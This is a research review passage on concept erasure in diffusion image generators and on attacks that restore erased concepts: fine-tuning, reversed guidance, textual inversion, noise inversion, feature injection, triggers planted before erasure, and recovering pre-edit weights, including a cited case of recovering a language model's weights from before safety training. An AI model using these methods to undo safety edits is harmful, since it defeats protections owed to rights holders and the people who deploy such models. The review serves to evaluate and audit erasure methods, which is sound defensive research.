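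### Ten objects and five styles

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object and the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to restore each concept in two ways. The figures below come from the first version of their paper.

One way was DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a generator a particular subject, such as the user's own dog, from a small set of pictures. The user picks a rare string of letters as a new word, and fine-tuning ties the pictures to the prompt "a photo of a" followed by that word. So that the model does not forget what other dogs look like, it also trains on pictures of the general class. The quantity to minimise is

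$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{reference}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{class}},$$

where both terms are the ordinary error in predicting noise, first on the reference pictures and then on the class pictures. Liu and Zhang weighted the two equally and trained for 500 steps.

The other way, which they call ESD-Attack, is ESD with the sign of its guidance changed. It trains the model to match

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c_a,t)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)\big],\qquad \gamma>0,$$

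where $c$ is the erased concept, say a church, and $c_a$ is a broader one, say a building. The term in brackets is the direction in which the word "church" steers the picture. This training changed only the attention layers and took about 200 steps.

The table gives the share of images, in per cent, in which ResNet-50 recognised the object:

| Object | Original model | After ESD | ESD, then reversed guidance | ESD, then DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, then reversed guidance | UCE, then DreamBooth |
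|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0.00 | 9.75 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.75 | 9.00 |
| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 78.25 | 54.25 | 0.00 | 43.00 | 98.50 |
| Church | 77.00 | 4.75 | 74.50 | 40.50 | 25.00 | 76.00 | 78.50 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 99.25 | 81.00 |
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 95.25 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 90.50 | 15.00 |
| Tench (a fish) | 68.00 | 0.00 | 71.95 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 29.50 |
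| Average of ten | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

Reversed guidance undid ESD almost perfectly. For most objects the score came back to within a few points of the original model's, whether that had been high or low. UCE gave a more mixed picture. French horns returned and tench hardly did, while golf balls had never gone away. (The paper's text gives 59.03 for the average after UCE and reversed guidance, but the ten results average 48.80.)

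Even so, UCE was stable under unrelated fine-tuning but not under training aimed at the concept. A company that had tested its edited model only with unrelated fine-tuning would have missed this.

Liu and Zhang also timed restoration on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. It took 245 seconds on average with DreamBooth and 369 seconds with reversed guidance. The test concept was the cassette player, which the original model drew recognisably in only one image in fifteen, so there was little to restore. Both procedures ran for a set number of steps, which determined the times, and the model may have reached its final quality earlier or still have been improving at the end. Even so, an attempt takes only minutes on a consumer card, which matters to a rights holder whatever the explanation for its success.

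### New pictures in, new pictures out

Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept but leave the model's underlying representation of it largely intact. Restoring a concept with DreamBooth is weak evidence for this, because DreamBooth supplies pictures of the concept and would presumably make even a model trained without any images of golf produce a golf ball. Liu and Zhang come close to this objection when they describe a "paradox" between erasing concepts and personalising models, since anyone can use personalisation to put a concept back.

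Some of the scores are better explained by the model learning the concept anew than by it recovering what it knew. After erasure with UCE and fine-tuning with DreamBooth, the classifier recognised a chain saw in 98.5 per cent of images, against 77.25 per cent for the original model. A model that had only regained its old knowledge should score about the same as before, but one trained on a few clear pictures of chain saws can score higher because its images resemble those pictures.

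The same excess is larger for styles. ESD lowered the average CLIP rating from 0.219 to 0.093. Reversed guidance brought it back to 0.217, but DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, with Caravaggio reaching 0.971. Knowledge that the original model was already using cannot explain an average three times as high as that model's.

These ratings are suspiciously high. In the tests of MACE, the original model's pictures scored the equivalent of about 0.30 for prompts that named an artist, which is a typical CLIP score for a picture that fits its caption. A rating of 0.971 is far above that, so Liu and Zhang may have computed theirs differently. Their two style experiments also give the same original model different ratings for Picasso, 0.296 and 0.249, and two of the printed averages for UCE do not match the five results above them. The direction of the changes is probably right, but their exact size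 is unreliable.

DreamBooth sometimes made the erased concept less recognisable instead of restoring it. Golf balls were recognisable in 68.5 per cent of images after erasure with UCE, but in only 15 per cent after DreamBooth was then applied. Fine-tuning on a small set of pictures can damage a model's existing abilities, and such damage evidently caused part of this drop. A low score after DreamBooth therefore does not prove that the erasure held.

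DreamBooth also attaches the pictures to a new word. If the model draws a French horn in response to that word, it can produce the object again, but the old name may still not work. The difference hardly matters to the owner of a character, but it matters to a researcher because it leaves open whether the training repaired the link that the erasure had broken or built a separate one.

### Where the reversed guidance comes from

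Reversed guidance needs no outside pictures of the concept, so it should be better evidence that the concept survived erasure, but this depends on which model supplies the predictions in the formula. If the erased model supplies them, the information must have survived. If the original model does, training copies the concept from it into the erased model, and the same procedure would work on a model that had never learned the concept.

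The paper is unclear about whether the target uses the original model or the erased one. It writes the erased model as $\theta'$ and the restored model as $\theta''$, but the target contains a plain $\theta$, which would naturally mean the original. However, the discussion of the results attributes the effect to "the internal noise-prediction signals within the erased models".

A short calculation favours the original. Write $d$ for the direction in which the concept's name steers the original model:

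$$d=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t).$$

ESD trains the erased model to respond to the name with $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta d$. Suppose that it succeeds exactly and leaves the prediction without a prompt unchanged. In the erased model the name then steers by $-\eta d$, away from the concept. If the erased model supplies the predictions, the target for restoration becomes

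$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c_a,t)-\gamma\eta\,d .$$

This would push the model further from the concept and deepen the erasure. With the original model's predictions, the last term is $+\gamma d$, which points towards the concept. Real training never hits its target exactly, but the average score rose from 0.48 per cent after ESD to 76.68 per cent, which is hard to explain with a formula that points away from the concept.

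UCE raises a similar difficulty. It makes the model treat "French horn" like a neutral term, so the erased model's own guidance for that name should produce something generic. Yet French horns rose from 2.5 to 99.25 per cent. Copying explains the tench less well, since it reached only 4.5 per cent even though the original model drew it well. Perhaps 200 steps were too few to overcome some of UCE's edits.

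Gandikota and colleagues' ESD takes its target from a frozen copy of the original model. An adaptation that changed only the sign would keep that copy as the teacher. The paper does not establish whether its restoration method did this, so its strongest result cannot yet count as proof that the erased model retained the concept.

The calculation also lends support to Liu and Zhang's general view. If ESD erases French horns perfectly, the model steers by $-\eta d$, so it still contains $d$ and must represent a French horn in some form to avoid generating one. Training with the opposite sign for $\gamma$ could in principle recover the object from the erased model alone, and success would be much better evidence for their view than either of the two published procedures.

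### The comparison with a retrained model

Liu and Zhang also give a formal criterion. They count a concept as not removed if a small change to the parameters or the prompt gives the model any chance of producing it. They do not say how small the change must be, and a model retrained without the concept would probably fail too. For example, a few hundred steps of DreamBooth on pictures of a new cartoon fox change the parameters only slightly, and afterwards the model draws the fox. Failing the criterion therefore does not show that erasure left any of the concept in the model.

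A comparison of learning speed would do so. Take the erased model and a retrained model, fine-tune both on the same pictures of the concept with the same settings, and record how many steps each needs to reach a chosen quality. If the erased model gets there much sooner, it had a head start. With $n_e$ and $n_r$ for the two numbers of steps, the head start is

$$s=1-\frac{n_e}{n_r}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a studio's cartoon fox is to reach a detector score of 0.80 and that both models receive the same ten pictures:

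| Invented result | Steps for the erased model | Steps for the retrained model | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much knowledge survived | 40 | 400 | 90% |
| Almost all of it is new learning | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| The erased model learns more slowly | 600 | 400 | −50% |

The fox comes back in all these cases, so a paper that reported only the final score would describe them identically. The studio would be right to feel misled in the 40-step case. In the 380-step case, the company has come about as close to removal as anyone could ask, even though the fox reappears.

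A negative head start is harder to interpret. ESD trains a model to steer away from the fox, and fine-tuning may first have to undo that. The erasure may also have damaged the model so that it learns everything slowly. To test for such damage, the researchers could teach both models a second character that neither has seen. If this takes 800 steps in the erased model and 400 in the retrained one (again invented numbers), the erased model learns at half speed in general. Its 600 steps for the fox would then be fewer than expected, which would suggest that the model kept some knowledge of the fox.

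The number of pictures should be tested in the same way. With three pictures, the erased model might still reach 0.80 while the retrained one never does, because three pictures do not show what the fox's tail looks like from behind. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured how restoration after MACE grew with the number of images and steps, but only for erased models and with images of other celebrities. The comparison also needs these measurements for a retrained model.

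Retraining Stable Diffusion is prohibitively expensive, but there are cheaper substitutes. Researchers could compare an erased character with several similar characters invented after the model's training data was collected, although this comparison is rough because some characters are easier to draw than others. They could also choose reference pictures that omit a detail of the character. If every picture shows a fox character from the front and the restored model correctly draws the emblem on its back, the emblem did not come from those pictures.

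Siddiqui and colleagues included a retrained model in their work on image classifiers. Its accuracy on the removed examples stayed at about 50 per cent under the same further training that restored them in the other models. Liu and Zhang have no equivalent for image generators, because they compare their restored models only with the original.

### Several concepts at once and newer generators

Later methods restore more, but they do not fill this gap. *LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to restore several erased concepts with a single round of fine-tuning. For each concept, it trains the model on a set of example pictures labelled with the old name, using the ordinary noise-prediction error. This repairs the link between the erased name and its picture, which DreamBooth does not do, but both methods supply new material.

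Restoring many concepts together is difficult because they share weights. Every name passes through the same key and value matrices, so a training step for one concept also affects the others. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the error for two concepts, a small step of size $\lambda$ that improves concept $j$ changes the error for concept $i$ by approximately

$$-\lambda\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle .$$

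The two concepts improve together when the product is positive, but improving one worsens the other when it is negative. Sun and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the model's predictions for different concepts closer to orthogonal, so that they interfere less. They also check during generation whether the image is close to the target concept, and keep it from drifting. They report faithful restoration of multiple concepts after several erasure methods, with examples for UCE and two related methods, RECE and SPEED. Some of that success may be due to the check, which is again a form of outside help.

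*LURE* also contains a theorem stating that fine-tuning can recover an erased concept. The theorem calculates the parameter change that returns the erased model to its original behaviour. Such a change always exists, even for a retrained or random model, because the difference between its weights and the original weights is one. The formula for the change includes the original parameters, so the theorem shows only that someone who already has them can restore the concept. It does not show how much of the concept the erased model has kept. The proof further assumes that certain matrices of second derivatives are invertible, which does not follow from the smoothness of the network.

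*Erased, But Not Forgotten* reports that 3.57 megabytes of added parameters are enough to restore erased concepts on FLUX, the newer family of generators. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, or about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the addition is roughly 0.015 per cent of the model's size. A LoRA that teaches a model an entirely new character may also take up only a few megabytes, because it builds on the model's existing ability to draw fur, faces and cartoon outlines. The small size of the addition therefore does not prove that almost all of the erased concept was still in the model. It does matter in practice, because people can easily share such a small file.

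*Concept Score Relearning* applies one training objective to both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. Earlier methods worked on only one model family, because Stable Diffusion predicts noise whereas FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction of travel between picture and noise. The new method builds its training target from whichever quantity the model predicts. A common procedure like this would suit the missing comparison, because researchers could apply the same training to erased and retrained models of different designs.

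### Taking the erasure off again

Restoring a concept requires no training when the erasure can be separated from the model. If a company erases a character with a LoRA and distributes that LoRA as its own file, users can leave it out. A user who has the LoRA file and a model it was merged into can subtract the LoRA to recover the original model.

Some erasure methods add a separate component to the model and leave its original weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text to Image Diffusion Models*, insert a small gated module that removes the concept only from the region of the image where it appears. This preserves the rest of the image better than changing the whole model does, but whoever controls the software can remove the module. *Set You Straight* (2025) makes the same objection to all methods that leave the original parameters unchanged, and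 argues that erasure in publicly available models has to alter the weights.

Altering the weights helps only if nobody can work out the alteration. UCE's formula shows how compact it can be. Write $M$ for the matrix that the formula inverts. For a single erased embedding $c$ with the neutral target $c_*$, the edit changes each matrix by

$$W-W^{\text{old}}=W^{\text{old}}(c_*-c)\,c^{T}M^{-1},$$

which is one column multiplied by one row. In the largest cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a matrix has 1,280 × 768 = 983,040 entries, but the column and row together have only 2,048. Anyone with the original and the edited model can extract this patch and apply it backwards, even to a version that someone has since fine-tuned for another purpose. The erased model alone does not reveal it, because many different originals could have led to the same result.

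It may be possible to recover a model's original weights from several edited versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) considers versions that different people have made by merging LoRAs into the same unpublished model. Each version has weights $W_i=W_0+B_iA_i$, where $W_0$ is the shared original and $B_iA_i$ is the change made in that version. Each change is a low-rank matrix, meaning that a few of its columns and rows determine the rest. With enough versions, these conditions leave only one possible original. The researchers recovered the weights of Stable Diffusion from a handful of personalised versions, and also recovered the weights of a large language model from before its safety training.

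Whether recovering the common source undoes erasure depends on what that source is. If customers fine-tune one erased release, the source is that release, so recovering it does not restore the concept. The danger arises when a company keeps its original model secret and publishes several versions with different things erased, for example one without a certain studio's characters and another without a certain illustrator's style. Their common source is the original, which still has all the erased concepts. UCE's edits for a few names have low rank, as the formula shows, so they fit the assumption. ESD's changes in general do not. Horwitz and colleagues did not test erased models, so this is an extrapolation from their result.

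Restoring an erased character to Stable Diffusion has little practical importance because the original model is available for download. This limits the practical relevance of every Stable Diffusion experiment that needs the original weights, since a person who has them can already generate the character.

### Further erasures and merged models

Companies will receive requests for removal one after another, and each new erasure is another edit to a model that already contains earlier ones. The algebra of UCE shows what can happen. Suppose a company has erased $c_1$ and then erases $c_2$ from the resulting matrix $W_1$. The output for the first name changes by

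$$\big(c_2^{T}M^{-1}c_1\big)\;W_1(c_*-c_2).$$

The first factor is a single number that measures how much the two names overlap after allowing for the list of protected concepts. If it is near zero, the first erasure stays as it was. Otherwise, the output for the first name shifts along the line between the second concept and the neutral target. This shift can restore the first concept only if the two concepts are closely related, such as two heroes in similar armour.

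Bookkeeping errors are a greater risk. If an engineer starts the second edit from a stored copy of the original model and lists only the new name, the first erasure is lost. The list of protected concepts can also cause this error. Protecting $c_1$ keeps it erased if the edit starts from $W_1$, but preserves the character if the edit starts from the original model. A company that processes requests with UCE should therefore either start each edit from the latest version or return to the original and erase every name requested so far.

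Methods that rely on training offer less certainty. When a company removes a second celebrity with a method such as SalUn, which also trains on the remaining images, it gives the model ordinary training on other celebrities. Similar fine-tuning restored faces after ESD, so the second removal could partly undo the first. Sun and colleagues' argument about shared weights supports this suspicion, although they present the overlap between concepts as a general observation, not a guarantee. A simple experiment could check this by erasing ten characters in sequence and testing all of them after every step.

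Merging models is common among people who share versions of open-weight generators. They average the weights of two models to combine, say, the colours of one with the line work of the other. Let one model be the original plus an erasing edit $\Delta_e$, and the other the original plus some unrelated fine-tuning $\Delta_f$. With a share $\beta$ of the second model, the result is

$$W_0+(1-\beta)\,\Delta_e+\beta\,\Delta_f .$$

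Mixing an erased model equally with another model halves the strength of the erasure. After a UCE edit, the key and value for the erased name would lie midway between those of the neutral term and those of the character, provided that the other model's fine-tuning had not changed them. We cannot tell from the algebra whether this is enough to produce a recognisable character, because that depends on how the rest of the network responds. Mixing two models with different erasures weakens both erasures in the same way, even if the person mixing them has no interest in either character.

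An erased character can return when someone averages the model with a related model that never underwent the erasure. This isn't evidence about the quality of the erasure, since the knowledge came from the other model. But it matters to the character's owner, because merging could undo even an erasure that would survive any amount of fine-tuning.

### Triggers planted before the erasure

All of these changes come after the erasure. Grebe and colleagues (2025), in *Erased but Not Forgotten* (not the similarly titled work on FLUX), consider interference before it. Someone secretly trains the original model to associate a harmless-looking trigger, such as an unusual word, with a concept. A company then erases the concept in good faith. Prompting with the concept's name may no longer produce it, but the trigger still can.

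Across six erasure methods, the planted trigger brought back erased objects in up to 94 per cent of attempts and erased celebrities in up to 82 per cent. These are the highest rates, so they do not show how well the trigger usually works. Some of the methods search for other ways of evoking the concept, but they did not find the trigger.

The experiment avoids one weakness of DreamBooth because nobody shows the model a picture of the concept after the erasure, so whatever the trigger produces must have survived in the weights. The survival is partly artificial, however, because planting the trigger gave the model a route to the concept that an ordinary model would not have. The result proves that an erasure method can close the known routes to a concept and leave the ability to generate it in place, but the experiment doesn't measure how many unplanned routes an untampered model contains.

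Rights holders are at risk because many companies build on models they downloaded from someone else and cannot easily tell what was done to the weights earlier. Testing the erased model with the character's name, its synonyms and descriptions of the character's appearance would not expose a trigger that only its maker knows. A company can fully vouch for an erasure only if it also knows the model's history before the erasure.

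## Audits that leave the erased model's weights unchanged

Fine-tuning and weight edits change the model being tested, which makes it hard to tell where a restored concept came from. Other researchers keep all of the erased model's weights fixed and change only the text input, the starting noise, the half-finished image or the model's internal signals while it runs. If the concept reappears, either the model still had it or the intervention supplied it. Some researchers have also restored concepts with specially constructed prompts, but the audits below test the model more directly.

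A probe can supply a lot of information to a model without changing its weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding of a word is a list of 768 numbers. The starting noise for one picture has 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture that the decoder turns into pixels. The noise could therefore encode the whole picture, so getting a French horn from carefully chosen noise may be weak evidence that the model itself can draw one.

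### A new word for the erased concept

The first broad audit of this kind appeared in 2023. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, examined seven methods, including ESD, UCE and two that only steer generation while the model runs. They used textual inversion, a technique for teaching a generator a new word. The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only the embedding $v$ of an invented word until it fits a few pictures of the concept:

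$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\big[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,v,t)\|^2\,\big].$$

This is the ordinary noise-prediction error. The pictures came from an image search. Pham and colleagues then generated 500 images per object with the new word and ran them through ResNet-50. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Object | Original model | After ESD | ESD, new word | After UCE | UCE, new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
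| French horn | 99.3 | 0.0 | 81.6 | 0.4 | 99.4 |
| Church | 79.6 | 0.8 | 87.4 | 10.0 | 82.2 |
| Tench | 79.6 | 0.3 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| Average of ten | 77.9 | 0.2 | 60.1 | 2.9 | 59.4 |

The researchers suspect that erasure works much like an input filter, so the old name stops working but other embeddings still produce the concept. UCE's formula fits this description, since it redirects the listed names and has no term for finding other inputs that produce the same picture.

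Pham and colleagues ran two checks on whether the example pictures could have supplied the concept. They first compared textual inversion on concepts that Stable Diffusion's training data covered well and on concepts it probably lacked. They then trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all the digits and one with a digit left out. In both checks, textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing concept. The digit experiment is a small version of the comparison with a retrained model that Liu and Zhang's study lacks. It is also a demanding test, because the other nine digits contain most of the strokes needed for the tenth.

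The object results are therefore good evidence that much of the knowledge survived. The style results are less clear. Fifty participants rated how well pictures matched an artist's real work, and the restored styles scored higher than the original model's imitations. As with DreamBooth, this suggests that the example pictures contributed to the result.

### Starting noise that reproduces a photograph

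In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took pictures of erased concepts, with their captions, and ran the erased models backwards to calculate the noise from which the models would produce each picture. They tested nine erasure methods on six subjects, including churches, parachutes, tench and Van Gogh's style. The erased models reproduced the pictures closely, with an average PSNR of about 25 decibels or more. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, and a higher value means a closer match.

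A close match alone is little evidence that a model remembers a concept, because the noise can encode the picture. The researchers cut a photograph of a church into small blocks and shuffled them. A model from which churches had been erased still roughly reproduced the shuffled image, which it had no plausible reason to remember. When the researchers put the blocks of the model's output back in order, CLIP's rating for "church" was only 10 per cent below that of the original photograph, although a classifier no longer recognised a church. At 15 decibels, the match was much poorer than for ordinary pictures, so the method doesn't work equally well on all images.

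They therefore rely more on how plausible the recovered noise is. If $D$ is the distance between the likelihoods of the recovered noise and those of truly random noise, their measure is

$$d=\frac{D(\text{pictures of the erased concept})}{D(\text{ordinary photographs})}.$$

Thorough erasure should make the erased concept's noise far less plausible than that of ordinary photographs, and so give a high ratio. The researchers illustrate good erasure with a ratio of 43, but the highest they found was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many erased models scored about the same as the original model, and some ratios fell below 1.

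Even when the ratio is near 1, a user may still be very unlikely to come across the recovered noise by chance. In one example that Rusanovsky and colleagues plot, the random noise that the generator normally draws has an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91. The recovered noise averages about 24,400 for one set of pictures and 24,900 for the other. Both are more than ten standard deviations above the average for random noise.

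The ratio shows that someone who already has a picture of the erased concept can get the model to reproduce it about as easily as other photographs. A model that had never learned what a parachute looks like might give the same result, since it would treat the photograph like any other unfamiliar arrangement of shapes, but Rusanovsky and colleagues did not test such a model. They also found at least ten widely separated noise patterns for each picture they tried, and suggest that complete erasure may be intractable. That conclusion depends on counting a model's ability to reproduce a supplied picture as memory.

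### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind MACE) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. A model that avoids a concept has learned to steer away from it but could still draw it. If the concept has been destroyed, the model is unlikely to draw it whatever the input. Prompts still guide such a model, so the erased concept's name tends to produce a similar concept. ESD is an obvious candidate for avoidance because its training target points away from the concept.

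They compared UCE and both forms of ESD with four other methods:

- Gradient ascent increases the model's error on pictures of the concept.
- Task Vector fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for inputs that still evoke the concept and trains the model against them.
- RECE repeats a UCE-like edit for embeddings that still bring the concept back.

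The tests covered ten objects and three artistic styles. Besides textual inversion, Lu and colleagues let the original model carry out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and had the erased model finish the picture. In another test they added random noise after every step:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=(\tilde x_t-\alpha\epsilon_D)+\eta\,\epsilon .$$

The bracket is the ordinary denoising step, and $\eta$ sets the amount of added noise $\epsilon$. This lets the model wander further from its usual path. They repeated the test with different amounts of noise and kept the picture with the highest CLIP rating. The table gives detector scores in per cent:

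| Method | Concept's name | Learned word | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
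| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

The added-noise test gives the clearest evidence that knowledge survived, because random noise contains no information about churches or French horns. Luck is unlikely to explain the 30.7 per cent after ESD-x. Keeping the best of several pictures favours lucky results, but the same rule gave only 1.1 per cent for STEREO and 2.7 per cent for gradient ascent.

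Finishing a picture that the original model began is weaker evidence, since the original model has already settled much of the composition after ten steps. The researchers also had the models fill in a masked part of a picture. Their classifier looked at the whole picture, including the unmasked part, so its scores of 62 to 69 per cent reveal little. The pictures themselves are more informative, as the Task Vector model filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* even though it had resisted the learned word.

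Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO come closest to destruction, but they also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Most probes will fail on a model that draws everything badly, so their failure does not show that one concept was removed cleanly. The two categories also look more like ends of a scale than separate kinds. STEREO's models completed the erased concept in 3.2 per cent of pictures when the original model ran the first five steps, but in 21.2 per cent when it ran the first ten.

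Lu and colleagues also tracked what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure grows stronger, which offers another clue to whether the concept was destroyed or only avoided. Models erased with gradient ascent or Task Vector often settled on one consistent substitute, as expected if the concept was destroyed, while ESD produced more varied pictures. The researchers concede that a model that only avoids a concept can also settle on a consistent substitute.

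### The effort needed to regenerate a concept

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, replaces the question of whether a concept can return with a measure of how much help it needs. Suppose that $E$ is the event that the finished picture shows the concept. The ideal measure is

$$\mathcal B(E)=-\log P(E),$$

where $P(E)$ is the probability that the erased model produces such a picture by itself. For a chance of one in a million, $\mathcal B$ is about 13.8.

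A mathematical result from 1998 expresses the same quantity as effort. Let someone nudge the picture by a small amount $u_t$ at every denoising step, and let the cost be half the sum of the squared nudges. The lowest average cost of always reaching $E$ then equals $-\log P(E)$. In practice, a computer searches for cheap nudges by minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_t\|u_t\|^2\Delta t+\lambda\max\big(0,\;\tau-h(x)\big),$$

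where $h(x)$ measures how clearly the finished picture $x$ shows the concept and $\tau$ is the required level. Two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, must both recognise it. They supply information, since they know what a church looks like and guide the nudges towards one. Unlike the other audits, this one counts that help as part of the result.

To check the measure, Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each model with ordinary prompts and used other classifiers to count how often the concept appeared. After UCE, the effort for churches was 75.9 and they appeared in 85.9 per cent of the pictures. After RECE, the effort was 279.4 and they appeared in 7.0 per cent. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, the rank correlation between effort and appearance was −0.76. In all 18 comparisons of two methods on the same concept, the concept appeared less often with the method that had the higher effort.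 Eleven of these comparisons involve Safe Latent Diffusion, which only steers generation while the model runs and is easy to tell apart from the other methods. The other seven compare methods that edit the weights.

The absolute effort values mean very little. Taken literally, an effort of 75.9 implies a probability of about $10^{-33}$, yet the classifier found churches in most of the pictures. Zhu therefore claims only that the rankings hold. A longer search lowered the effort for churches after RECE from 240 to 146, and repeated searches differed by 8 to 38. A low value proves that there is a low-effort way to produce the concept again, but a high value may only mean that the search missed one. Gas pumps after UCE had an effort of 286 but still appeared in 26 per cent of pictures.

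A company can also measure what the audit checks more simply, by generating 1,500 pictures and counting those that show the erased concept. The audit would be most useful when that count finds nothing, but there is less evidence for such cases. Zhu gives two examples, parachutes and Thomas Kinkade's style after UCE. In both, the erasure passed tests with prompts, but the concept returned with moderate effort.

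In Zhu's results, the concept was harder to restore after ESD than after UCE, the reverse of the fine-tuning experiments. The median effort was 210 after ESD and 116 after UCE, and the search brought back the concept in two of five ESD models but in all eight UCE models. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that unrelated fine-tuning restored objects almost completely after ESD and hardly at all after UCE. Both results can be right because Zhu's search measures how far the current weights are from drawing the concept, while fine-tuning measures how easily training changes those weights. A company therefore needs to run both kinds of test, even if it passes one.

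### Thirty features from the original model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervene in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes on while the model runs. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a long list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called features, and some of them respond to particular things, such as cats. The audit has five stages:

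1. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They keep the cases in which the original model draws the concept and the erased model does not.
2. They pick the three places in the network, out of 38, where the original model responds most to the concept.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder for each place on the original model's activations, then use it to read both models.
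4. At each place they choose ten features that responded to the concept before erasure and respond much less afterwards.
5. While the erased model draws new scenes, they add these 30 features to its activations at a strength chosen beforehand.

For the fourth stage, each feature gets the score $V=A(1-R)$. Here $A$ measures how strongly and consistently it responds to the concept in the original model, and $R$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that response which survives erasure. The fifth stage changes the activations $h$ to

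$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi).$$

The list $\pi$ holds the original model's values for the chosen features, $W_d$ converts them back into activations, $\sigma$ restores the usual scale, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added signal. This signal is the same for every prompt, at every step and in every part of the picture, so unlike starting noise, it cannot carry the layout of a particular image.

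As a control, the researchers put the same values on other features chosen at random. They tried six erasure methods, including the recent SPEED and SDErasure, on thirteen concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases. The researchers ran each of these with two rules for choosing the three places, and the table gives the detector scores for the more successful rule. A dash marks a combination without enough usable cases:

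| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Cat | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Seurat's style | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.78 | – | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Monet's style | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stormtrooper | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.35 | – | 0.31 | – |
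| Spider-Man | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.55 | – | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Pikachu | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The random control never exceeded 0.14, except for bicycles after SDErasure, where it reached 0.44. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if its score is at least 0.2 above the control's and passes a significance test. By that rule, the concept was recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations. These were 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and explicit images, and 14 of the 39 for artistic styles, characters and logos.

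Some of the highest scores overstate how well the concept was recovered. In most of the successful bicycle tests, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person the prompt had asked for. The recovered Seurats may have scored well because of their dots of paint, since the detector was sensitive to a competing label for pointillism in general. Unsuccessful pictures often showed fragments of the concept, such as cat fur without a cat, or Pikachu's ears on a white animal.

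The researchers also made some choices after seeing test results, so they call the main experiment exploratory. They then rebuilt the test for cats erased with UCE and fixed every setting before generating new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random control and 21 for the original model. The effect is real but much weaker than the 0.76 in the table. In a separate sample, human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the added features and in 2 of 20 with the random ones.

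A small trial on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator, was less conclusive. After the English springer, a breed of dog, was erased, the detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures made with the added features, 8 made with the random ones and 6 made with neither.

### Did the added features contain the cat?

Shi and colleagues warn that both the dictionary and the added values come from the original model. The erased model may have kept the concept with the usual route to it blocked, or it may have built something new from what the probe supplied. In one of their tests, they added the cat features to a cat-erased model while it was drawing dogs. A classifier found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, against 3 of 40 with the random features. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the added features could produce a cat that no prompt had mentioned.

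Still, thirty numbers do not describe how to draw fur, whiskers and paws, so some part of the model must turn the signal into a picture. The layers outside cross-attention probably do this, and five of the six methods left them unchanged. But some of what those layers contribute may be general knowledge of animals, which a model retrained without cats would also have.

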